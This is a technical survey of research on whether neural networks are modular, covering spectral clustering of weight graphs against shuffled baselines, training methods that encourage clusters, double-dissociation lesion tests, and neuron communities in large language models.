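On average, 9% of a group's connection weight is on edges that leave the group. If all 16 weights equal 1, each group has volume 16 and the edges leaving it have a total weight of 8, so the n-cut is $\frac{8}{16}+\frac{8}{16}=1$. This is the lowest n-cut of any division of this uniform graph into two groups.

Finding the best division of a large network is computationally intractable, so the researchers approximate it with spectral clustering. Let $A$ be the matrix of edge strengths and $D$ the diagonal matrix of degrees. The algorithm computes the $k$ eigenvectors of $I-D^{-1}A$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each neuron has one entry in each eigenvector. The algorithm uses these entries as the neuron's coordinates and groups neurons that lie close together.

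In the clustered example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same entry for every neuron. The next eigenvector is $+1$ on one group and $-1$ on the other. Multiplying it by $A$ gives $2\times1-2\times0.1=1.8$ times the same vector, so its eigenvalue is $1-1.8/2.2=0.18$. The signs of its entries identify the two groups, and the eigenvalue equals the n-cut. In general, the sum of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues is a lower bound on the n-cut. In the uniform graph, six eigenvectors share the eigenvalue 1, and none indicates a particular grouping.

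### Shuffled weights as a baseline

A network can have a low n-cut simply because it has few connections. Suppose that pruning, the removal of the smallest weights, leaves only four of the 16 weights in the example. If these four lie at random positions, then in about two-thirds of cases they form at least two unconnected pieces, so the network has an n-cut of zero. (The graph leaves out neurons that have lost all their connections.)

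The researchers therefore distinguish absolute clusterability, a low n-cut, from relative clusterability, a lower n-cut than that of networks with the same weights in random positions. They usually make 50 copies of the trained network, shuffle the weights within each layer of each copy, and cluster the copies. If the trained network were no different from the shuffled copies, it would have the lowest n-cut of the 51 networks just under 2% of the time.

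The clustered example has high relative clusterability. Its eight strong and eight weak weights can be arranged in 12,870 ways, and only 18 of those have an n-cut as low as 0.18. The uniform graph has no relative clusterability, because shuffling equal weights leaves the graph unchanged.

Shuffling preserves the list of weights in each layer but not the total weight at each neuron, so a network can look unusually unclusterable compared with its shuffles. For example, if the four surviving weights connect two neurons to the same two neurons in the next layer, the n-cut is 1. Two-thirds of the shuffles have an n-cut of 0 because they spread the weights over more neurons, which breaks the graph into pieces.

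### Neurons with jobs but no clusters

In the earlier picture of neurons with jobs, the weight between two neurons depends only on their jobs. A network can follow this rule exactly and still have no clusters. For example, suppose two neurons have job A and are active when the first input is 1, and two have job B and are active when the second input is 1. In the next layer, two neurons with job C have weights of $+1$ from the A neurons and $-1$ from the B neurons, and two with job D have the opposite weights. With ReLU activation, the C neurons are active only when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, and the D neurons only when the second is 1 and the first is 0, so adding their outputs computes exclusive-or.

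Every weight has an absolute value of 1, so the weight graph is uniform and the n-cut is 1. Clustering finds neurons that connect mainly to each other, but neurons with the same role have the same pattern of connections and need not connect to each other. In this example, comparing the signed weights would reveal the roles, because the two C neurons have identical incoming weights and the D neurons have the opposite ones. A high n-cut is therefore not evidence that a network lacks organized roles.

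In very wide networks, random starting weights can also hide the learned structure. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's networks at a width of 10,000, the learned part of a weight is about 1% of the size of the initial part. The two parts are about as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so even if all the learned parts were inside perfect clusters, the average absolute weight in those clusters would be only about 0.005% higher than elsewhere.

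### Small fully connected networks

The group's first experiments appeared in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, then gradually pruned 90% of the weights while training continued. They divided each network into four clusters and compared its n-cut with those of 320 shuffled versions of the network. Seven of the ten networks trained on MNIST had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions, as did all ten trained on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

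On CIFAR-10, only one of ten networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. These networks took small greyscale versions of the photographs as input and classified only about 42% of test images correctly. With dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, nine of ten networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles.

The 2021 experiments used 12 clusters and 50 shuffles, with five networks for each training method. On MNIST, all the methods in the table reached about 98% test accuracy.

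| Training method | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and L2 penalty | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Pruning and L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

In the experiments, dropout made clusters stronger on every data set. This is surprising because one might expect a neuron to spread its incoming weights widely when any of its inputs could disappear, which would make clusters weaker. The experiments did not establish the cause.

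An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, which pushes many of them close to zero. An L2 penalty adds their squares. The L1 networks had far higher n-cuts than the same networks with their weights shuffled, probably for the same reason as in the four-weight example. If the remaining large weights are concentrated on a few neurons, shuffling scatters them and breaks the graph into pieces.

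The L2 results depend partly on the researchers' decision to retrain some of the networks. These networks had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. The researchers thought the low values did not represent most of the network, so they retrained until the n-cut was clearly above zero.

Most connection weight still crosses cluster boundaries. In the pruned MNIST networks, an average of 74% of a cluster's weight connects it to other clusters, compared with 77% in the shuffled networks. With dropout, the average is 70%. The 2020 paper describes its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

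The results were similar with 4, 7, 10 or 12 clusters, but with two clusters, none of 40 networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. This is probably because the algorithm separated early layers from late ones. If weights had the same average size throughout the network, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.34, close to the measured values of 0.31 to 0.33. Shuffling weights within a layer doesn't change the total weight between two layers, so the shuffle test cannot detect structure in a division of this kind.

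### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image. In the graph of such a network, each point is a channel, meaning all the neurons that share a set of filters. The strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the filter that connects them.

Clusters are much less consistent in small convolutional networks. Of five trained on MNIST without dropout or penalties, none had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions. All five trained with an L2 penalty did before pruning, with an average n-cut of 8.05, compared with 10.25 for the shuffled versions. After pruning, none did, and the average was 10.75, compared with 9.76 for the shuffled versions.

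The researchers also trained VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. With pruning but no dropout, the networks had an average n-cut of 8.13, compared with 3.60 for their shuffles. With both pruning and dropout, the averages were 6.34 and 7.98, and each of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. The same architecture trained on the same data can therefore be less or more clusterable than its shuffles, depending on whether dropout is used.

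They then examined six published models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared each with 100 shuffles.

| Model | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1% |

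All six models were more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles, but the differences are small. ResNet-50's n-cut is only 1.4% lower than that of its shuffles, although this amounts to about 60 standard deviations because shuffles of such a large network barely differ from each other. Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut, but its shuffles have almost the same value, so the low n-cut comes almost entirely from its architecture, in which layers contain parallel branches, rather than from what it learned.

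### Whether pruning alone produces the clusters

Pruned networks have lower n-cuts, so the researchers tested whether pruning alone creates the clusters. They trained networks on pictures made of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 such pictures, the networks could not learn the labels, and their accuracy stayed at the 10% expected by chance. Training alone left the n-cut at 10.29, within the range for untrained networks. Pruning reduced it to 9.34, but the shuffles averaged 9.33, and none of the ten networks was more clusterable than all its shuffles. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference.

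With only 3,000 random pictures and longer training, networks could memorize the labels. After pruning, their n-cut was 8.75, compared with an average of 9.15 for their shuffles, and each of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. Pruning lowers the absolute n-cut whether or not a network learns, but relative clusterability appeared only when the network learned something. The n-cut is about 10.3 for an untrained network and 8.88 for a pruned MNIST network, and about two-thirds of that drop also occurs in a network that learned nothing.

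In another test, the researchers shuffled only the non-zero weights and left the pruned positions empty. Representative trained networks had lower n-cuts than these partial shuffles, so the sizes of the remaining weights contribute to the clusters. The partial shuffles had lower n-cuts than full shuffles, so the positions of the remaining weights contribute too. These positions also depend on learning, because training determines which weights are small enough to prune.

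Pruning isn't necessary for clustering either. All five unpruned MNIST networks trained without dropout or penalties had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, but only by 1.4% on average. Bushnaq and colleagues' argument that learning favours modular solutions does not depend on pruning, so it could explain this effect. But such a small effect is weak support for their argument, and the experiments did not measure the free directions it relies on.

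The memorization result also limits what we can infer about a task from a network's clusters. Random pictures with random labels have no natural parts, yet networks that memorized them were about as clusterable as networks that learned to recognize digits.

### Tasks with separate parts

Researchers can test directly whether separate computations produce clusters by designing a task that needs separate computations. In one experiment, they squeezed two MNIST digits side by side into one picture. In the "different" version, the digits were chosen independently and the network had to output the last digit of their sum, so it could process the halves separately before combining them. In the "same" version, both halves showed the same digit, which was also the answer, so there was less reason to process them separately.

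| Task, with pruning | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, same | 8.92 | 9.04 | 99.5% |
| Digits, different | 8.46 | 9.18 | 94.0% |
| Clothing, same | 8.45 | 8.80 | 94.7% |
| Clothing, different | 8.64 | 9.05 | 72.4% |

For digits, the n-cut was 8% below the shuffles in the "different" version and 1% below in the "same" version, as the researchers had predicted. For clothing, it was 4.5% and 4% below, and the "different" version had the higher absolute n-cut. The versions also differ in difficulty, so separate processing does not fully explain even the result for digits. Convolutional networks that received the two images in separate input channels showed a small effect in the same direction.

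Shared intermediate results may be another cause. In one task, networks had to compute 512 polynomials of two inputs, all sums of terms from the same set of eight, apart from a constant. A network could compute each term once and combine the terms in its output layer. With pruning, the n-cut was 8.01, compared with 9.30 for the shuffles. The relative difference was larger than in any of the MNIST networks in the table above, and it appeared in all five runs.

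Mixing different kinds of input did not have this effect. The researchers trained networks on a mixture of MNIST digits and pictures of vertical lines, which the networks had to count. If networks developed a separate cluster for each kind of picture, the n-cut should have been lower for the mixture than for either data set alone. With pruning and no dropout, the n-cut for the mixture was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone.

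### Why other researchers found trained networks unclusterable

In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) describe pretrained models as "highly unclusterable". They wanted clusters that a researcher could study separately, which requires the connections between clusters to be near zero. A network can have a lower n-cut than every shuffled version of itself and still fall far short of this standard.

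Their measure also differs. In the version that Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use, clusterability is the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters,

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}.$$

Squaring gives large weights more influence. In the worked example with weights of 1 and 0.1, the weights inside clusters make up 91% of the total absolute weight but 99% of the total squared weight. A network can therefore score 0.99 even when 9% of its absolute weight lies between clusters.

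In addition, $C$ applies to one weight matrix at a time, whereas n-cut applies to the whole network. A cluster in a whole network can contain neurons from several neighbouring layers, which keeps more connections inside it. In the 2020 experiments, when an untrained network was divided into four clusters, about 60% of a cluster's connection weight linked it to neurons outside the cluster, compared with 75% in a single matrix with equal weights and four equal clusters.

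Golechha and colleagues found $C=0.6$ for two clusters in a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.5 for arbitrary clusters. Grouping neurons by how similarly their weights' gradients behaved during training worked slightly better than grouping them by the weights themselves, but the clusters were still closely connected. In Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, $C$ was 0.24 with four clusters, slightly below the 0.25 expected for arbitrary ones.

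Arbitrary clusters are a less demanding baseline than shuffled weights, because a clustering algorithm can exploit chance patterns and find clusters even in a random matrix. For a 64-by-64 matrix of independent normal weights, a rough calculation from random matrix theory gives the share of the weight inside two spectral clusters as about 0.56 for absolute weights and 0.60 for squared weights. The CIFAR-10 network has a layer of this size, so a score of 0.6 there might not reflect any learned structure. A shuffle test on the same matrix would show whether it does.

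The two groups' results are compatible. Filan and his co-authors found that trained networks are often slightly more clusterable than the same networks with their weights shuffled, but their figures also show that most connection weight is between clusters rather than within them. Golechha and colleagues studied unpruned networks, for which the earlier experiments had also shown only small effects in fully connected networks and inconsistent effects in convolutional ones.

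### Training networks to form clusters

Both groups also changed the training procedure to produce clusters. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* adds the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the loss, because a low n-cut requires small eigenvalues. Training then reduces them along with the errors. The researchers tested this only on small networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and digits of 7 by 7 pixels, because calculating the eigenvalues took a lot of computation. This was partly because of a coding problem that they discovered late.

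Another method needs less computation and changes only the starting weights. It randomly assigns each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplies weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and those between neurons with different tags by 0.6. These factors keep the average absolute weight unchanged.

| Method, with pruning | Weight leaving clusters, ordinary and modified training | Test accuracy, ordinary and modified training |
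|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue penalty, small digits | 59% and 46% | 93.4% and 89.6% |
| Tagged starting weights, MNIST | 74% and 48% | 98.4% and 98.3% |
| Tagged starting weights, Fashion-MNIST | 72% and 52% | 89.4% and 89.3% |
| Tagged starting weights, MNIST, convolutional | 87% and 85% | 99.3% and 99.3% |

The eigenvalue penalty increased the error rate of pruned networks from 6.6% to 10.4%, a substantial increase, although the researchers describe the loss of accuracy as small. The penalty did not reduce the accuracy of unpruned networks, but on average they had a higher n-cut than their shuffles. Tagging has almost no downside and works well in fully connected networks, but it had little effect in convolutional ones, where the researchers used a weaker version.

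The success of tagging shows that training can preserve clusters that were there at the start. Those clusters don't depend on the data, since the tags are random.

Golechha and colleagues instead reward a high $C$ during training. In the 2025 version, they divide a layer's neurons into equal blocks in storage order. They found no lasting benefit from choosing the blocks by spectral clustering. This makes sense because neurons with independent random starting weights are exchangeable, so no grouping has an advantage before training.

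Small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with four clusters reached a clusterability of 0.99 with about the same accuracy as ordinary networks. Two passes of further training raised Pythia-70m's clusterability from 0.24 to 0.97. Modularity may reduce performance more on harder tasks. After training on chemistry problems, the ordinary version of Google's language model Gemma performed better than the modular one.

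They also trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It solved the task completely even though every part of it was fully clustered. Its internal representation of numbers had a pattern of frequencies very similar to the one other researchers had found in ordinary networks, which suggests that both use the same algorithm. If so, networks can use the same algorithm with or without clusters in their weights, and measuring clusters cannot determine which algorithm a network uses.

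In 2023, Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced another method, brain-inspired modular training, which assigns each neuron a position in space and penalizes connections in proportion to their length. Strongly connected neurons therefore tend to end up close together. Golechha and colleagues note that a variant also swaps neurons to find better positions, which takes so much computation that it can be done only occasionally during training. IAIFI, an institute for research on AI and physics, lists scaling the method to large language models as an open question.

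### Whether clustered networks have smaller circuits

A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. Golechha and colleagues found a circuit for each CIFAR-10 class, such as "dog" or "truck", by repeatedly removing connections that made little difference to performance on that class. Circuits in ordinary networks had on average 61% more parameters than those in clustered networks. On MNIST, the difference ranged from 8% to 68%, depending on the digit.

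Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 paper in July 2025, saying that some of its interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques "did not scale well". The 2025 paper still reports that circuits become smaller, but it finds that clusters specialize no more than groups of neurons in ordinary networks do.

The smaller circuits are at least partly a direct result of the penalty. With four equal clusters, three-quarters of the weights in a clustered layer connect different clusters. The penalty pushes these weights close to zero, so they can contribute little to any circuit, whether or not the clusters are meaningful. Comparing clustered networks with networks that have had the same number of weights removed at random would show how much of the reduction in circuit size comes from the grouping itself.

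Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect clustered networks to be simpler. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with its number of neurons $n$, and interpretability researchers often assume that each such direction can represent a separate feature. Up to constants in the exponent, splitting the layer into $k$ equal clusters reduces the count from $e^n$ to $k\,e^{n/k}$. This calculation assumes that every feature lies within one cluster. If the next layer reads from all clusters, as it can when training produces clusters in only one matrix, a feature can still spread across several clusters. The clusters would have to match from layer to layer to form larger modules that a researcher could study separately.

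## Whether the parts of a network do separate work

Even in a perfectly clustered network, the clusters may not do separate work. The usual test for separate work is the double dissociation, which comes from neuroscience. Suppose that damage to one brain region impairs face recognition but not reading, and damage to another impairs reading but not face recognition. This pattern is evidence that the two abilities depend on separate tissue. A neural network has functional modularity if disabling each of two parts separately produces the same pattern.

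Finding neurons whose removal harms one task but not another is not enough to show that parts of a network do separate work. If disabling some neurons lowers accuracy on a hard task from 90% to 60% and leaves accuracy on an easy task at 99%, the hard task may just be more fragile, and any damage of that size might have the same effect. Finding a second group of neurons whose removal harms the easy task but not the hard one would rule out this explanation.

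### What clusters and selective neurons leave open

Clusters in the weights do not establish a double dissociation. Random tags can produce clusters before a network has seen any data, and the clusters that Golechha and colleagues trained were no more specialized than other groups of neurons. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) cites an earlier experiment in which modules did not always have separate functions, even when the connections between them were extremely sparse. A single connection can be enough to link two modules' functions if it carries a number that the receiving module needs for everything it does.

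Selective neurons, which respond more to one feature or task than to others, are also weak evidence of separate work, because a network may not use everything it represents. For example, in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained ten recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every time step. Each network received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report one of them, depending on a context signal. One direction in activation space accounted for 77% of the variation in motion strength, and another accounted for almost as much for colour. But removing either direction while the network was running changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

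Filan tested clusters more directly. He compared each cluster's neurons in a given layer with random groups of the same size from that layer, looking at importance and coherence. Importance is how much the network's performance depends on a group, which he tested by disabling the group. Coherence is how consistently a group's neurons respond to the same features of the input, which he tested with feature visualization, a method that constructs an input that strongly activates the group.

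Some but not all of the groups that clustering found were both important and coherent. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, grouping neurons by their activations produced unusually many coherent groups, a result that was statistically significant across five networks. However, a group's importance is measured by how much removing it harms performance on the whole task. A group whose removal lowers accuracy equally on all ten classes would count as important without having a separate function, so these lesions do not yet show a double dissociation.

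### Grouping neurons by their inputs or by their effects

Whether one finds a double dissociation also depends on which functions one tests. For example, suppose a network has four neurons that receive input from a picture. Neurons 1 and 2 respond to the left half, and neurons 3 and 4 to the right half. Output A adds neurons 1 and 3, and output B adds neurons 2 and 4. Removing neurons 1 and 3 destroys output A and spares output B, and removing neurons 2 and 4 does the reverse, so grouping the neurons by output gives a double dissociation between the outputs. Removing neurons 1 and 2 damages both outputs, which then respond only to the right half of the picture. Removing neurons 3 and 4 leaves them responding only to the left half, so grouping the neurons by input gives a double dissociation between the halves of the picture.

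Lange and colleagues examined whether the two ways of grouping agree in trained networks. Their "upstream" measures call two neurons similar if the inputs affect them in the same way, and their "downstream" measures do so if the neurons affect the output in the same way. One measure of each kind is

$$S^{\text{up}}_{ij} = \big|\mathrm{Cov}(h_i, h_j)\big|, \qquad S^{\text{down}}_{ij} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\Big|,$$

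where $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and both averages run over the data. The second is a Hessian with respect to activations, not parameters. The other two measures compare how sensitive the neurons are to small changes in the input, and how sensitive the output is to small changes in the neurons. With a normalized version of each, this makes eight measures.

They then searched for the clusters with the highest modularity score $Q$, which is the share of all similarity that lies inside clusters, minus the share expected from each neuron's total similarity alone. In the four-neuron example with unrelated picture halves and squared error, the grouping by inputs scores 0.5 under the upstream measure and the grouping by effects scores −0.5. Under the downstream measure, the two scores are reversed.

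The disagreement also appeared outside contrived examples. In simple fully connected networks, the upstream measures mostly agreed with one another on which neurons belong together, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Dropout greatly increased the modularity score, and weight penalties had more modest effects. Only the downstream measures reflect how a neuron affects the output, so clusters of neurons that are active together may be a poor guide to which neurons one could remove without harming a given ability.

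### Separate work in mixed neurons

Two functions can be separable even when every neuron takes part in both. Suppose one task needs a number $a$ and another needs a number $b$, and two neurons store them as $h_1 = a+b$ and $h_2 = a-b$. Removing either neuron ruins both tasks. But $h_1+h_2$ depends only on $a$, and $h_1-h_2$ only on $b$. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, set the coordinate proportional to $h_1+h_2$ to zero and rotate back, the neurons hold $b$ and $-b$, so only the second task still works.

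If instead $h_1 = a+b$ and $h_2 = b$, no rotation fully separates the tasks. We have to remove the direction $(1,0)$ to delete the first task without affecting the second, and $(1,1)$ to delete the second without affecting the first. These directions are not perpendicular, so they can't both be axes of a rotated coordinate system. The coordinates $h_1-h_2$ and $h_2$ do separate the tasks, but changing to them stretches the space as well as rotating it.

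Saha and colleagues turn these cases into three nested tests. They transform the activations $h$ into $z = Qh$ and divide $z$ into a part for each of two tasks and a remainder. The matrix $Q$ may only reorder neurons in the strictest test, it may be any rotation in the next, and it may be any invertible matrix with limited stretching in the loosest. To test a division in a recurrent network, they set one part of $z$ to zero at every time step, transform back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue. Their double dissociation index is

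$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(s_1, s_2) - \max(c_1, c_2),\; 0\big),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own part is missing, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the drops when the other task's part is missing.

The networks that reported motion or colour were 87.2% accurate on both when intact. Without the motion part, accuracy fell to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Without the colour part, it fell to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The smaller intended drop is 31.4 points and the larger unintended one is 3.6, so these averages give an index of 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so an index above about 0.37 would require damaged networks to do worse than chance. Only the invertible maps produced this dissociation. Reordering neurons gave an index near zero for every subspace size tested, as did rotation.

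In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks at once, and the networks reached an accuracy above 95% on each. Some networks used the activation function softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which stays between −1 and 1. The researchers compared two tasks with no computation in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In softplus networks, the activity of 74% of neurons varied mainly during one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in tanh networks.

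| Division of the activations | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the neuron row, neurons are assigned to tasks by how much they vary in each. A search for a better assignment raised the index for tanh networks only to 0.08. These results indicate that tanh networks do have modules, but that the modules don't line up with individual neurons. Earlier researchers had looked at single neurons and concluded that tanh networks lack modules.

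The separation is incomplete. In the motion-and-colour networks, removing the remainder, which belongs to neither task, lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so each task also relies on activity that is shared or redundant.

### Whether the search could create the separation

An invertible map on 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so a search might find a division that the network does not use. The map's training objective reduces this risk somewhat, because it requires each part to contain enough information for its own task but does not reward the map when lesioning a part damages that task or spares the other. The lesion tests then run the original network on new trials.

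Other choices favour high scores. Saha and colleagues computed an approximation to the dissociation index every 100 rounds of training and kept the version of the map that scored best. Their invertible-map figures for the 11-task networks, 0.70 and 0.47, match the highest values across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits they tested. Choosing the best of many attempts raises a score even when the attempts differ only by chance.

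Saha and colleagues ran controls on the ten motion-and-colour networks. The learned maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. These controls make it very unlikely that flexibility alone explains the dissociation in those networks. Saha and colleagues did not report the same controls for the 11-task networks, which produced the main results.

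For the 11-task networks, the evidence comes from pairs of overlapping tasks. In one pair, the first task was to compare two stimuli, and the second was to compare them after a delay, which also requires memory. In another, the second task required the same comparison plus attention to a cue. The index never exceeded about 0.05 for either pair, even with the most favourable settings. The search therefore doesn't find separation in every pair, but these pairs were poor candidates for separation because damage to a shared comparison should harm both tasks. Testing the tanh networks with random maps and shuffled answers would be a better check. Selection among attempts seems unlikely to account for the whole value of 0.47, but it may have inflated that value.

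### Retrieval instead of lesions

For vision and language models, Saha and colleagues tested the parts mainly by retrieval. They did not damage the model, although their abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation. They rendered 100 scenes in 100 artistic styles and divided a vision model's activations into a content part and a style part. For each picture, they found its 99 nearest neighbours in each part and counted how many showed the same scene and how many had the same style.

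In the vision model Swin-Base, reordering neurons hardly separated style from content. Neighbours in the style part were 1.1 times as likely to share the picture's style as neighbours in the content part. The ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with an invertible map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other architectures gave similar results, but in ResNets the style part was barely selective under any map.

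The language experiments compared syntax with meaning. For each test sentence, a language model wrote 70 paraphrases and 70 sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. A score of 0 means that the intended part is no better at retrieval than the other, and 1 means that only the intended part succeeds. GPT-2 XL scored 0.00 for both syntax and meaning when the map could only reorder neurons. An invertible map raised the scores to 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for meaning.

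The concern about flexible search is stronger here, because training directly rewards what the test measures. Training pulls pictures of the same scene together in the content part and pictures in the same style together in the style part. Still, success on new pictures shows that the model's activations contain both kinds of information in a separable form. With randomly permuted labels, the ratios for Swin-Base stayed close to 1, so the maps cannot impose arbitrary categories. The method also failed, as it should, to separate the content of a picture of a digit from the identity of the digit. Some maps were extreme, however, stretching certain directions about 10,000 times more than others.

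None of this shows that the model uses the two parts for separate work. The motion direction in the recurrent networks was also easy to read, but it was almost irrelevant to what the networks did. As a next step, Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content part and checking whether the model loses object recognition but can still judge textures.

### Specialization in large language models

Studies have reached different conclusions about how specialized the parts of language models are, partly because the studies use different tests. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) studied Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, three variants of one model. They pruned the models to see which components each dataset depended on, listed the skills each dataset required, and grouped components that supported similar skills.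 Each group had a distinctive mix of skills, but the skills did not cluster into familiar categories such as memory or language.

They then fine-tuned only the group of components that matched a dataset's skills, and compared this with fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen components. The matched group's weights changed more, but fine-tuning it did not give clearly higher accuracy, and fine-tuning all the components worked best. This is evidence against strict specialization. However, fine-tuning tests where a model can learn a skill, which may not be where the skill already is, so the original model could still have a double dissociation.

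Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, searched three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for groups of neurons that are active on the same texts. Their algorithm sorts neurons and texts into matching groups at the same time. It maximizes the product of the average activation within groups and a term that penalizes very small groups. With ten groups in the 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 20.8, compared with 12.9 for the best of five standard clustering methods.

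A higher score is unsurprising, since the algorithm optimizes that score and the other methods don't. The groups are also separate by definition, because each neuron can belong to only one. Yu and colleagues report that their groups correspond better to meaningful topics and help with downstream tasks. But activity on the same texts is an upstream measure, and Lange and colleagues found that such measures give little information about which neurons have similar effects.

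*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing a double dissociation in large models. It tests six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two problems, multiplied by how strongly its activation affects the model's preference for one answer over the other.

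For each task, they selected the top-scoring 0.1% of neurons. The sets for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average when the tasks were in the same domain and by 3.0% when they were in different domains. They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from the alternative problem and measured accuracy on every other task.

| Domain of the damaged neurons | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop on tasks in other domains |
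|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Each domain's neurons mattered more for that domain than for the others, as a double dissociation requires. This pattern was clearest for language and weakest for social reasoning. Han and colleagues found similar results with other thresholds, and when they set the activations to zero or to their average.

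Shared vocabulary could produce the same grouping, since social problems mention people and physical problems mention objects. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, which has learned these words but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. In direct controls for prompt similarity, meaning alone also did not explain the whole pattern.

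The scoring method limits this conclusion because it selects only neurons whose activity differs between problems with different answers. A neuron that recognizes addition problems is equally active on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so it scores zero, however important it is for producing the answer. The four domains may therefore have distinct answer-specific neurons and still share much of the underlying processing.

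### Small groups of neurons that recur

Han and colleagues chose their tasks in advance. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together and asked afterwards what the groups do. For each of 10 million prompts, they estimated every neuron's influence on the model's most likely next token $\hat y$ as

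$$\Big|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h}\,\Big|,$$

and kept the five most influential neurons in each layer. They connected two neurons if both appeared for the same prompts far more often than their separate frequencies would predict. A standard algorithm then divided the resulting graph into communities. Unlike the weight graphs of the previous section, this graph connects neurons that influence the same predictions, even if no weight links them.

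They tested each community on new prompts by measuring the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after an intervention. KL divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A community is necessary for a prompt if removing it causes a divergence of at least 0.7. It is sufficient if removing the other neurons in the same layers, except a few that are active on nearly everything, causes a divergence of at most 0.2. Removing the community along with those neurons must also have a large effect, since otherwise sufficiency would be trivial.

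One community, of six neurons in six layers, makes the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", removing these neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping only those six neurons and four that are always active, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

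None of the six neurons is necessary on its own. In a closer test on 100 prompts, removing any one of them left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, even though one neuron in layer 14 can perform most of the function alone. An experimenter who removed neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A mean-field description of the typical neuron leaves out functions that depend on so few neurons.

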